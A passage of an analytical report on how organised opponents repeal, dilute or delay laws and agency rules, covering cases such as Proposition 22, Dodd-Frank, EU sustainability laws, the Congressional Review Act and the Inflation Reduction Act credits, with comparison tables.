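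They could do this because Proposition A was an ordinary statute, which Missouri's legislature can repeal by a simple majority even if voters approved it. Opponents would have needed another public vote to undo a constitutional amendment.

Voters in Alaska and Nebraska approved paid sick leave on the same day as Missouri's voters. Nebraska's legislature soon exempted businesses with ten or fewer employees, while Alaska's requirement took effect as planned in July 2025. Legislators therefore reversed one of the three policies and weakened another within a year. Three laws are a tiny sample, but they were recent, faced organized business opposition, and fared much worse than the narrowly approved referendum policies in Freitas-Groff's data.

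### AB 5 and Proposition 22

Companies sometimes prepare their campaign against a law before it is enacted. California's AB 5, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2019, made it much harder to treat workers as independent contractors. Under its test, a worker is an employee unless the company can show that it does not control how the person works, that the work falls outside the company's usual business, and that the person runs an independent trade of the same kind. The second condition was the hardest for Uber and Lyft to meet, because driving passengers looks very much like their usual business.

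Uber, Lyft and DoorDash had pledged $90 million for a ballot measure while the bill was still in the legislature. Their initiative, Proposition 22, classified app-based drivers as contractors. It also promised them guaranteed earnings for time spent on a trip or delivery, and promised some of them a payment towards health insurance. The companies spent about $200 million, roughly ten times as much as their opponents. The measure passed in November 2020 with 58.6% of the vote.

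A state judge ruled Proposition 22 unconstitutional in 2021. An appeals court reversed most of that decision in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024. Opponents can't easily change it through the legislature either, because most amendments need a seven-eighths majority. Missouri's voter-approved sick leave law had no such supermajority requirement.

This was close to a full reversal for drivers but a dilution of AB 5 as a whole, which remains in force for most other workers. By the time of the vote, legislators had also exempted several other occupations after freelance writers, musicians and others complained, without $200 million in spending.

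Heavy spending does not guarantee a win. Californians had rejected Proposition 23, the oil-funded attempt to suspend the state's climate law. The gig companies had an advantage over that campaign because they could reach voters through their own apps and warn that rides would become scarcer and more expensive.

### Why veto referendums succeed so often

US voters have decided more than 500 veto referendums since 1906 and struck down about two-thirds of the laws. That share covers only laws that reached the ballot, which are unusual. It is not the repeal rate for all laws that face organized opposition, and that rate is hard to find.

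Five hundred votes in 120 years is about four a year, spread across more than 20 states whose legislatures each pass hundreds of laws annually, so well under 1% of laws face such a vote. Opponents in California need more than half a million signatures within 90 days, which usually means paying people to collect them. Few groups will spend that money without first commissioning a poll, and they can drop the effort if the poll shows that the law is popular.

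The count also omits petition drives that never reach the ballot. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all serious drives fail this way and the laws they target survive. A two-thirds success rate at the ballot would then mean that only one-third of all serious drives succeed.

The two-thirds figure also leaves out cases in which opponents got much of what they wanted without a vote. Seattle repealed its employer tax under the threat of a referendum. In 2023, fast-food companies in California withdrew a referendum that had already qualified for the ballot, after legislators agreed to replace the law with a compromise.

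A referendum can be worth the cost even for a group that expects to lose, because the law is usually on hold until the vote. In 2020, California banned the sale of most flavored tobacco, and the ban was due to take effect in January 2021. Tobacco companies qualified a referendum against it. Voters upheld the law in November 2022 with 63% in favor, but the delay had let the companies sell the products for almost two more years.

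## Bank, corporate and agency rules: reversal by amendment, delay and disapproval

In California, tobacco companies delayed a law by collecting signatures for a referendum. Opponents of a US federal or EU law cannot force a referendum, but they can often get much of what they want without repealing the law. An amendment can exempt most of the companies the law covers, a postponement can delay their costs, and Congress or an agency can cancel the detailed rules that implement it. Since 2010, banks, manufacturers and oil companies have benefited from all of these methods, though the laws have not been repealed.

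### The Dodd-Frank Act

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis. It is one of the longest US laws, at 2,300 pages according to Georgetown University's *An Overview of the Dodd-Frank Act and Its Evolution*. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and a council to watch for risks to the whole financial system. It required large banks to undergo stress tests, which estimate whether they would survive a severe recession, and to write "living wills", plans for their own orderly failure. Its Volcker Rule limited banks' trading on their own account.

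In June 2017 the House voted 233 to 186 for the Financial CHOICE Act, which would have removed much of Dodd-Frank. The Senate never voted on it. Narrower changes were more successful.

| Part of the Act | What it did | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps push-out rule | Made banks move many derivatives trades out of their federally insured units | Congress narrowed it to a small class of trades | December 2014 |
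| Resource extraction rule | Made oil, gas and mining companies publish their payments to governments | Congress disapproved it; regulators issued a weaker version in 2020 | February 2017 |
| Arbitration rule | Stopped financial companies from using contracts to block group lawsuits | Congress disapproved it | November 2017 |
| Strict supervision | Applied automatically to banks with at least $50 billion in assets | Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion | May 2018 |
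| Volcker Rule | Limited banks' trading on their own account | Congress exempted small banks | May 2018 |
| CFPB funding | Gave the bureau up to 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses | Congress cut the ceiling to 6.5% | July 2025 |
| Stress tests and living wills | Prepared large banks for a crisis | In force for fewer banks | – |

Congress narrowed the push-out rule in a spending bill that kept the government open. It also used budget laws to remove parts of the Affordable Care Act. The New York Times reported in 2013 that Citigroup's recommendations made up more than 70 of the 85 lines in an earlier House bill on the push-out rule.

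The 2018 law passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31, with support from both parties. It raised the threshold, which helped regional banks, and also gave relief to community banks, which have customers in every state. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply strict standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets.

### Did the 2018 change cause the bank failures of 2023?

Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, would have faced stricter requirements under the original threshold. In a review led by Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve concluded the next month that the bank's managers had failed to control basic risks and that supervisors had been too slow to act. The Fed also blamed the 2018 law and its own implementation of that law, which it said had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. It estimated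 that under the earlier rules the bank's easily sold assets would have been about 9% below the required level in December 2022 and 17% below in February 2023.

A modest increase in those assets would probably not have stopped the run, because customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Fed's stress tests at the time also focused on recessions with falling interest rates, but the bank's losses came from rising rates. Congress's audit office emphasized poor management and slow supervisors in its own review that April.

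Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has long argued that supervision mattered more than the 2018 law. A preliminary review by the consultancy Starling supports part of her case. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports that she said the review had raised concerns about the Fed's divided responsibilities and its many committees, which delayed decisions. All these accounts agree that supervisors acted too slowly, but they disagree about whether the 2018 law contributed to the delay, and one bank failure is not enough evidence to settle the question.

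Congress did not restore the old threshold after the failures. Regulators proposed higher capital requirements in July 2023, but banks campaigned against them and regulators never completed the rule. By 2026 there were proposals to lower requirements instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* puts their net effect at a 5.6% cut in required capital for large banks below the very top tier. Five Democratic senators and two law professors said the cuts went further than Dodd-Frank allows (Roland 2026, *US bank capital plans violate Dodd-Frank Act, senators, law professors say*).

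Bowman also plans to raise the asset thresholds for tougher standards and adjust them every five years, Berry (2026) reported in October in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. She argues that a fixed dollar threshold gradually catches smaller banks as prices and the economy grow. That is a reasonable case for indexing, although inflation since 2010 explains only a small part of the increase from $50 billion to $250 billion. Supporters of further cuts cite the Fed's 2025 stress test. Americans for Tax Reform's *Congress Should Scrap Dodd-Frank Provisions to Unleash Growth* notes that the 22 largest banks would have kept capital of 11.6% after a severe downturn, against a minimum of 4.5%. But the banks built up that capital while the Act's requirements applied, so the result doesn't show that they would hold as much without those requirements.

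Congress is also considering a bank deregulation package, the Main Street Capital Access Act. By July 2026 it was approaching a House vote, and its sponsors had made technical changes to attract more Democrats, according to *Bank deregulation package inches toward House floor* (Williams, 2026).

### Europe's sustainability laws

The EU weakened two laws on corporate conduct much faster. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in December 2022, would have made about 50,000 companies publish audited information on their environmental and social effects. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in June 2024, required several thousand of the largest companies to look for and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains.

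In February 2025 the European Commission proposed an "omnibus", a package that amends several laws at once. The European Parliament approved the first part in April by 531 votes to 69. This part gave two more years to most companies that had not yet begun reporting, and it postponed the first due diligence duties by one year.

The second part, adopted by the EU in February 2026, cut the number of companies covered. The reporting law now applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The Commission estimated that its original proposal, with a much lower turnover threshold, would exempt about 80% of companies. The final version probably exempts closer to 90%. The due diligence law now starts at 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, which removes roughly 70% of the companies it would have covered, and its duties begin in July 2029. The EU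 also dropped that law's requirement for climate transition plans and its EU-wide rules on when victims can sue.

Both laws are still in force, so these changes count as delay and dilution. The companies still covered are the largest and account for far more than a tenth of the economic activity originally covered. But a company with 800 employees is now exempt from the reporting law, just as if the EU had repealed it.

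European business federations had pressed for the cuts. In his 2024 report for the Commission on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi had called both laws a burden on companies. In May 2025 the leaders of Germany and France called for the due diligence law to be abolished. ExxonMobil campaigned against it, and the governments of the United States and Qatar warned that it could endanger Europe's gas supplies. Some large companies, including Nestlé, Mars and Ferrero, had asked the Commission to keep the law's main duties. They had already invested in checking their suppliers and stood to lose an advantage if competitors no longer had to do the same.

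The June 2024 elections had also moved the Parliament to the right. In November 2025, after talks with its usual centrist partners failed, the center-right group passed its version of the cuts with votes from parties further right. That month, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission had prepared the omnibus without following its own rules on consultation and assessment. The Commission said the matter was urgent. It has since used another omnibus to postpone parts of the EU's AI Act.

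### The deforestation law that has not started

The EU's deforestation regulation, adopted in May 2023, bars companies from selling coffee, cocoa, palm oil, soy, rubber, wood and cattle products from land cleared after 2020. Companies were supposed to comply from 30 December 2024. Brazil, Indonesia, the United States and other exporting countries objected, and many companies complained that official guidance had come too late. Less than two weeks before the deadline, the EU postponed it by a year.

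A year later the EU postponed it again, to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for most small ones. This time the Commission had said its computer system could not handle the expected number of declarations. The second amendment also exempted books and other printed products, and no longer required many companies further down the supply chain to file their own declarations.

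More than three years after the law's adoption, no company has had to comply. A legislature that will not repeal a law can keep postponing it. Each postponement puts the companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage, which makes others less likely to prepare for the next deadline.

### How Congress cancels agency rules

Many US laws leave the details to agencies, which write them into rules. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a fast way to cancel a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) describes the procedure:

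1. The agency sends the finished rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office.
2. A member introduces a resolution of disapproval within about 60 days, not counting long recesses. The Act fixes its wording.
3. If a Senate committee does not act within 20 days, 30 senators can sign a petition to bring the resolution to the floor.
4. The Senate debates it for at most ten hours and votes. It needs only a simple majority, and opponents cannot filibuster or amend it.
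5. If the House also passes it and the president signs, the rule ends immediately, as though it had never taken effect.

The agency then cannot issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. The Act doesn't define the phrase. A few agencies have issued new rules on the same subjects and argued that they were different enough.

Presidents rarely sign resolutions disapproving their own agencies' rules, so the Act matters most after the presidency changes party. If Congress ends its session too soon after receiving a rule, the next Congress gets a new period to disapprove it. After the 2024 election, this lookback window covered rules submitted from 16 August 2024.

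The Act's supporters see it as a democratic check. Cramer (2026) quotes a statement by its Senate sponsors that rules could be "surprisingly different from the expectations of Congress or the public". But Congress cannot amend a rule under this procedure. It must accept or cancel the whole rule, so it cannot dilute the rule through compromise as it can with ordinary legislation.

### How often Congress disapproves a rule

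Congress disapproved only one rule before 2017, a Clinton-era workplace rule, in 2001. It disapproved 16 in the first Trump term, three in 2021 under Joe Biden, and 22 in 2025. By October 2026, the Congressional Research Service had counted 23 for the current Congress, including the 22 from 2025, which brings the total to 43. The 23rd is probably a ban on new mining in part of Minnesota's Superior National Forest, which both chambers had voted to cancel by April, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

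These counts can produce very different rates.

| Rules counted | Disapproved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All rules submitted, 1996 to June 2025 | 36 of 91,730 | 0.04% |
| Rules in the 2024–25 lookback window | 13 of about 1,100 | About 1% |
| Major rules in that window without court-ordered deadlines | 2 of more than 100 | Under 2% |
| Rules that members tried to disapprove in early 2025 | 16 of 47 | 34% |

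The first row comes from Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Congressional Review Act*, which argues that Congress uses the Act too little. The row's denominator includes thousands of routine notices about aircraft parts, harbor safety and fishing limits that nobody wanted to cancel, as well as rules issued when the president would have vetoed any disapproval. Presidents had vetoed 17 disapproval resolutions by the end of 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*.

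Only rules in the lookback window faced a hostile Congress and a willing president at the same time. No source gives their exact number, but *After Midnight* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2024) found that agencies were publishing about eight final rules a day. At that pace, they would have published about 1,100 between 16 August and the end of the session on 3 January. Of the 22 disapprovals in 2025, 13 were of rules from this window.

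The third row comes from The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*. It credits the White House office that reviews rules, which finished the most important ones in early 2024, before the window opened. Richard Revesz, a co-author of the article, ran that office at the time, so he was judging his own work. The count appears to omit a CFPB limit on overdraft fees, which the bureau expected to save customers up to $5 billion a year. Including that rule would raise the share to a little under 3%.

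The 34% in the last row is the closest figure to a conditional repeal rate. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bringing Out the Worst in Congress*, which argues for repealing the Act, counted 47 rules that members tried to cancel and 16 that Congress had canceled by the middle of the year. In Trump's first term, members targeted 36 rules and Congress canceled 16, or 44%. But introducing a resolution takes far less effort than an organized campaign, and some targeted rules may have had few serious opponents, so well-funded campaigns could succeed more often than these rates suggest.

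Most of the canceled rules were minor, such as one restricting motor vehicles in a single national recreation area. The overdraft rule and a fee on methane leaks from oil and gas sites were exceptions, and both had wealthy opponents. Six of the 16 rules carried out duties that Congress had imposed, so the agencies still have to write replacements.

The risk of disapproval also varies between presidential transitions. In 2009, Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency but did not disapprove any of the previous administration's rules, so a rate from 2017 or 2025 would have greatly overstated the risk that year.

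### Reaching beyond the window

The other nine disapprovals in 2025 used newer methods. Six canceled land management plans that the agency had never sent to Congress because it did not consider them rules. Members of Congress asked the GAO whether the plans were rules, and when it said yes, the period for disapproval began. *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones and Revesz, 2026) dates the oldest plan to April 2022. Congress had used this method once before, in 2018, against a 2013 CFPB bulletin on car loans. Any action since 1996 that an agency never submitted could now be at risk of disapproval.

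The remaining three concerned California's vehicle emission standards. Federal law lets the state set stricter standards than the national ones if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver, and 17 other states follow at least some of California's standards. Both the GAO and the Senate's adviser on procedure said the waivers were not rules, but Congress disapproved them anyway in 2025. This was a form of preemption because it blocked state standards that the EPA had allowed.

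The EPA tried to do the same with four more waivers in June 2026. On 2 September a federal judge temporarily ordered it to stop treating them as rules. Mondaq's *District Court Enjoins EPA From Reclassifying California’s Clean Air Act Waivers* notes that the order binds only the EPA, so Congress can still vote to disapprove the waivers. Two trade associations representing fuel companies joined the case against California. The judge wrote that they had resisted its waivers "at every turn", according to Random Lengths News' *Court Stops Trump’s EPA From Trying To Kill California’s Clean Air Regulations* (2026).

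### Why rules are easier to undo than laws

Repealing a law usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, while disapproving a rule takes a simple majority. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Half of 2025’s public laws are Biden rule killers* reported that 16 of the first 31 laws of the current Congress were disapprovals. The Center for Progressive Reform found that the disapprovals took an average of 82 days to pass, while agencies had spent almost four years on each of the canceled rules.

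An agency can also rescind its own rule without a vote in Congress. It must publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before making a final decision. This typically takes about a year, according to Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration?*. The Biden administration finished its vehicle emission standards early enough to protect them from disapproval by Congress. Under the next administration, the EPA rescinded the greenhouse gas standards in February 2026, and opponents of the rescission went to court. Counting only disapprovals therefore understates how many rules a new administration undoes.

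Courts make it harder for agencies to rescind rules. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. It held that an agency must give good reasons for removing a rule, just as it must for adopting one. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), it added that an agency need not prove the new policy is better than the old one. But the agency must acknowledge the change, and explain itself in more detail if it contradicts its earlier findings or if people rely on the old policy.

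These requirements have mattered in practice. The first Trump administration lost more than three-quarters of the court challenges to its agencies' actions, according to a count by New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity. The count includes actions other than rescissions and cases in which an agency backed down after being sued, so it isn't a failure rate for rescissions alone. Agencies lost many of these cases because they skipped steps or explained their decisions poorly, mistakes a more careful administration could avoid.

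Agencies that want to act faster often try to postpone a rule. Courts generally treat an open-ended postponement as an amendment that needs public comment, although agencies can sometimes skip the comment period if they show "good cause" or if the rule is already being challenged in court. Agencies can also ask a court to pause a lawsuit against the rule while they write a new one. The EPA did this in 2017 with the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon emissions from power plants. The Supreme Court had already suspended the plan, so pausing the lawsuit kept it from taking effect until the agency could rescind it.

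Disapproval by Congress avoids most of these obstacles. Unlike an agency, Congress does not have to explain why it is removing a rule. The Act also bars judicial review of actions taken under it, and the Congressional Research Service reports that most courts read that bar broadly.

### Time to the first weakening

| Law or rule | Adopted | First major weakening | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | July 2010 | December 2014 | 4 years 5 months |
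| EU sustainability reporting | December 2022 | April 2025 | 2 years 4 months |
| EU deforestation regulation | May 2023 | December 2024 | 1 year 7 months |
| EU due diligence | June 2024 | April 2025 | 10 months |
| CFPB arbitration rule | July 2017 | November 2017 | 4 months |
| Rules disapproved through the 2024–25 lookback | August 2024 or later | March 2025 or later | Under a year |

The median for the four laws is about two years, while Congress canceled the rules within months. The table includes only measures that opponents succeeded against, so it doesn't show how often measures are weakened.

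All four laws were first weakened before most of the affected companies had to comply with the provisions in question. Even the push-out rule, which was more than four years old when it was weakened, gave banks until July 2015 to comply. Companies could still avoid most of the cost and, as with the 1988 Medicare law, few people had yet gained anything they would notice losing.

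## What separates the laws that fell from those that survived

Opponents often attack a law before it has had much effect, and these early attacks sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Seattle's council repealed its employer tax before any company had paid it. Californians voted to keep their climate law two years before its trading system started. The best-developed theory of why some attacks succeed is about the US Congress, but many of the reversals described so far happened elsewhere.

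### Why Congress seldom repeals a law outright

In *Congress in Reverse* (2020), Ragusa and Birkhead ask why Congress repeals some laws and leaves others alone. Their answer, as Ragusa later summarized it, starts from the claim that repealing a law is harder than passing one.

The sponsors of a new law can trade favors for votes, but the sponsors of a pure repeal have little to bargain with. Laws also gain defenders. A benefit program typically gives a lot to a few people and spreads the cost across many, which helps it pass. Repeal would take a lot from those few people, who tend to fight harder to keep a benefit than they did to get it. The party that passed the law also treats it as part of its record, so its members will defend even a flawed law to deny their rivals a success.

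Ragusa and Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types and found that repeal bills were the least likely to pass either chamber or become law, even after they controlled for other features of the bills. However, Congress often removes provisions through a larger bill, as it did with most of the lost parts of the Affordable Care Act, and a count of repeal bills would miss many of these removals. The result is therefore good evidence that stand-alone repeal is hard, but weaker evidence that any particular provision is safe.

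Repeals spike when a cohesive party regains the majority after a long time in the minority. Such a party has a backlog of laws it wants to undo, and its members will let their leaders push the votes through. By 2000, for example, the Republican majority elected in 1994 had ended the Glass–Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking, as well as the main cash welfare program and the national speed limit. Control of both Congress and the presidency only weakly predicts repeals by itself.

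Ragusa and Birkhead found little sign that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. If they are right, working well protects a law from repeal less than its supporters might hope.

### Prohibition and right-to-work

Two older repeal campaigns make a useful test because the opponents eventually controlled Congress in both cases. Mayhew and Yan used spikes in newspaper coverage to identify these two and the campaign against the Affordable Care Act as the three major domestic repeal drives. They also confirmed that a major party had called for each repeal in its platform.

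The campaign to ban alcohol had stalled before the First World War. The war made grain scarce and German American brewers easy to portray as disloyal, and Congress approved the Eighteenth Amendment in 1917 without holding hearings. Enforcement depended partly on the states, which soon lost interest. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923, and other states later did the same. In 1926, state legislatures spent eight times as much enforcing fish and game laws as enforcing Prohibition.

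The Great Depression gave opponents of Prohibition a new argument, that a legal liquor industry would provide jobs and tax revenue. Democrats called for repeal in 1932 and won the election. Congress proposed the repeal amendment in February 1933, and the states ratified it that December.

The repeal of Prohibition fits Ragusa and Birkhead's theory only loosely. Congress voted before the members elected in November 1932 had taken their seats, and a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of each chamber. The election mattered as a signal to both parties. By then much of the country had stopped enforcing the ban.

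Section 14(b) of the Taft–Hartley Act fits the theory much better. It protects right-to-work laws, which stop employers and unions from making union membership a condition of a job. Democrats won back Congress in 1948 after promising to repeal the Act. But most members of each chamber in 1949, including many southern Democrats, had voted for it two years earlier and still supported it, so repeal failed. In 1965 Democrats held the presidency and large majorities in both chambers, but their attempt to repeal section 14(b) alone failed because the party was divided.

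Section 14(b) has lasted 79 years even though it pays no one, perhaps partly because it weakens the people who want to repeal it. Mayhew and Yan cite research finding that right-to-work laws lower the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 percentage points, apparently because weaker unions have less money and influence for elections. They call that estimate remarkably large, and it may be too high. Even a much smaller effect would matter in a close state, and 26 states had such laws by 2023.

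Mayhew and Yan put more weight on crises. The First World War, the strikes of 1946 and the financial crash of 2008 each helped Congress pass a law it probably could not have passed in normal times. Once a crisis ends, the unusual majority breaks up and the opponents regroup. This helps explain why these laws drew such large opposition campaigns, but not why only one campaign achieved full repeal.

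Three attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, so the 95% confidence interval for one win in three runs from just under 1% to 91%. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, opponents would still win at least once in three attempts about 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the top, they would win no more than once about as often. Ten wins in 30 independent attempts would narrow the interval to between 17% and 53%, but the United States hasn't had 30 campaigns of this size since 1900.

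### A forecast that met a budget bill

After the 2024 election, Ragusa used the theory to predict that the Inflation Reduction Act had a good chance of surviving the new Republican Congress. Democrats had passed the Act in 2022 without Republican votes. It subsidized clean energy through tax credits worth up to $730 billion over ten years, according to an estimate cited in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act’s clean energy* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025).

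Ragusa's reasons were sensible. Large companies stood to lose billions, Republicans disagreed about industrial subsidies, and much of the money was going to Republican districts. Republicans were fairly cohesive but not newly in power, because they already held the House and had controlled the whole government as recently as 2018. Others reached similar conclusions. Mihan and Fankhauser named 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal, and 18 had signed a letter in August 2024 asking their leaders not to end the credits prematurely. Brookings expected Republicans to hold 220 House seats to the Democrats' 215, so three defections could have defeated a bill that every Democrat opposed.

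In July 2025 the Reconciliation Act, which also added work requirements to Medicaid, heavily cut the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits. *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the cuts.

| Subsidy | What Congress did in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| New, used and commercial electric vehicles | Ended for vehicles bought after September 2025 |
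| Home solar panels and efficiency improvements | Ended after December 2025 |
| New wind and solar power | Limited to projects begun by 4 July 2026 or producing power by the end of 2027 |
| Other new zero-emission power, including nuclear | Kept in full for projects begun before 2033, with limits on foreign ties |
| Manufacturing of clean energy parts | Cut by about half, and extended to metallurgical coal |
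| Capturing and reusing carbon | Increased |
| Clean fuel | Extended by two years, with a lower maximum for aviation fuel |

The 2022 Act created or expanded 22 tax provisions, and Congress ended eight of them (36%), including smaller ones for vehicle chargers, new homes and commercial buildings. The savings that the Congressional Research Service lists for those eight add up to about $296 billion through 2034. American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA's Energy Provisions* puts the net revenue from all the energy changes at about $499 billion.

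Ragusa was right in the narrow sense that Congress did not repeal the whole Act. He had also warned that his forecast covered formal repeal and that Congress could undo laws in other ways. But a company that relied on his forecast when planning a wind farm for 2029 would have lost its subsidy. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate* describes the changes as essentially a full repeal for wind and solar. Under the definitions used here, Congress fully repealed eight provisions and diluted the Act as a whole.

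The theory suggests why the forecast was too optimistic. Stand-alone repeal is hard partly because its sponsors have nothing to offer in exchange for votes, but this bill also contained tax cuts that Republicans badly wanted. A Republican who wanted to save the credits would have had to help defeat the party's whole agenda. Of the 18 who signed the letter, 14 were still in Congress, and all 14 voted for the package, according to Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex*. The Spokesman-Review reported that Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts due to receive the most investment from the manufacturing credit, and all 17 supported the bill.

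Local interests can still change votes when less is at stake for the party. In 2023 the House voted on whether to allow new tariffs on solar panels, and 20 members broke with their parties. CSIS found that each solar factory in a Democrat's district more than doubled the likelihood of a vote for the tariffs. The vote concerned one issue and split the solar industry, because manufacturers wanted protection while installers wanted cheap panels. A member could side with a local factory without rejecting the party's position on climate policy.

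### Why paying people was not enough

The designers of the Inflation Reduction Act hoped that its subsidies would create their own defenders, an effect known as policy feedback. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik says laws last longer when they build supportive coalitions, divide their opponents, and lead consumers or firms to make investments that are hard to reverse. Ragusa cites Paul Pierson's 1994 book on welfare programs, *Dismantling the Welfare State?*, for the related idea that policies become entrenched over time.

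The Affordable Care Act gives the idea some support. Mayhew and Yan report that, other things equal, the 20 House Republicans who voted against repeal in 2017 did better in the next election than those who voted for it. Ignoring the law's beneficiaries apparently hurt members in the election.

Clean energy subsidies didn't work that way. For *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed 5,026 American adults in 2024 and measured how far each lived from new clean energy projects. They compared people within the same state and adjusted for local differences such as infrastructure and workforce. Those nearest a project were about six percentage points more likely to have noticed one, but no more likely to credit the Biden administration. The data rule out an effect on credit of more than about seven points.

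Governors received more credit than Biden for the new factories. They had sought it by making public statements about more of the factories than the White House did, and companies tended to thank state and local officials. Gazmararian and colleagues note that people who got jobs at the plants might feel differently, but their samples were not designed to study those workers separately. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* points to limited mobilization by workers.

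The pattern of cuts still supports part of Patashnik's account. Congress mostly spared investments that companies had already made, letting wind and solar farms that began construction before 2025 keep their original credits. It ended the vehicle credits within three months. People who had already bought an electric car lost nothing, and future buyers had no reason to organize. Nuclear power, which had Republican supporters, kept its subsidies. A subsidy seems to protect a law best when its recipients expect to keep receiving it and matter to the party in power.

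### Laws that impose duties and pay nobody

Most regulation pays no one, which should make it even weaker. Patashnik says a law is likely to run into trouble if its benefits are spread widely while its costs fall heavily and quickly on a few. His example is public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease. Such a rule may do a great deal of good, but people can't tell whether it kept them from getting infected.

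Companies that have already paid to comply with a duty may also defend it, as Nestlé, Mars and Ferrero did with the EU's due diligence law, though they didn't prevent the cuts. So may people who know they need the protection it gives them. Patashnik notes that from the beginning Americans liked the ban on charging sick people higher premiums and disliked the insurance mandate, and only the ban still works. Section 14(b) survived differently, by weakening its opponents.

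Freitas-Groff credits inattention for the survival of many referendum policies, but inattention does little to protect a rule that costs a few large companies money every year.

### The cases side by side

The table covers 23 laws, or distinct parts of laws, that organized opponents tried to undo. It leaves out agency rules, which are easier to cancel. The table gives the number of completed years from adoption to the decisive vote. For diluted laws other than the Affordable Care Act, it counts to the first major weakening instead.

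| Law | In force when attacked? | Years | New governing party? | Who saw the cost | Organized defenders | Route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Yes | 14 | Yes | Drinkers, brewers | Temperance groups | Constitutional amendment | Full repeal |
| Medicare catastrophic coverage | Partly | 1 | No | Better-off retirees | Few | Act of Congress | Full repeal |
| Australia's carbon price | Yes | 2 | Yes | Households, industry | Environmental groups | Act of Parliament | Full repeal |
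| Ontario's trading system | Yes | 2 | Yes | Households, industry | Environmental groups | Provincial government | Full repeal |
| Cook County's drink tax | Yes | Under 1 | No | Shoppers | Health campaigners | Same county board | Full repeal |
| Seattle's employer tax | No | Under 1 | No | Large employers | Housing campaigners | Same city council | Full repeal |
| Missouri's sick leave | Yes | Under 1 | No | Employers | Labor groups | State legislature | Full repeal |
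| Vermont's food labels | Yes | 2 | Not in Vermont | Food manufacturers | Consumer groups | Preemption | Replacement |
| AB 5, for app-based drivers | Yes | 1 | No | Gig companies | Unions | Initiative | Replacement |
| California's fast-food law | No | 1 | No | Restaurant chains | Unions | Deal to avoid a referendum | Replacement |
| Insurance mandate penalty | Yes | 7 | Yes | Uninsured people | Insurers, hospitals | Budget law | Nullification |
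| Canada's fuel charge | Yes | 6 | No | Drivers | Environmental groups | Government set the rate to zero | Nullification |
| Rest of the Affordable Care Act | Yes | 7 | Yes | Taxpayers, health companies | Patients, hospitals, states | Budget bills | Dilution |
| Inflation Reduction Act credits | Yes | 2 | Yes | Taxpayers, indirectly | Energy companies | Budget law | Dilution |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Partly | 4 | In the House | Banks | Consumer groups | Budget law, then amendment | Dilution |
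| Nebraska's sick leave | No | Under 1 | No | Employers | Labor groups | State legislature | Dilution |
| EU sustainability reporting | Partly | 2 | Parliament moved right | Companies | Investors | Amendment | Delay and dilution |
| EU due diligence | No | Under 1 | Parliament moved right | Companies | Some large companies | Amendment | Delay and dilution |
| EU deforestation regulation | No | 1 | Parliament moved right | Importers | Environmental groups | Amendment | Delay and dilution |
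| Taft–Hartley section 14(b) | Yes | 79 so far | Several times | Unions | Employers | Bills in Congress | Survival |
| California's climate law | Not the trading system | 4 | No | Energy users | Environmental groups | Initiative | Survival |
| Washington State's trading system | Yes | 3 | No | Drivers | Environmental groups | Initiative | Survival |
| California's flavored tobacco ban | No | 2 | No | Smokers, tobacco companies | Health groups | Referendum | Survival, after a delay |

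Opponents reversed 12 of the 23 laws, or 52%. They won full repeal of seven, replacement of three and nullification of two. They diluted or delayed another seven and failed against the remaining four, though they did delay one of those, the tobacco ban.

### Which explanations fit

Only four of the 12 reversals clearly followed a change of governing party. Ragusa and Birkhead's theory fits Australia and Ontario, where united parties returned to power after years in opposition, and it accounts for the failures of 1949 and 1965. It also helps explain why the Affordable Care Act survived in 2017, when Republicans were divided over it. In the other eight reversals, opponents didn't need a new majority because they took the issue to voters, persuaded Congress to override a state, or changed the minds of people already in office.

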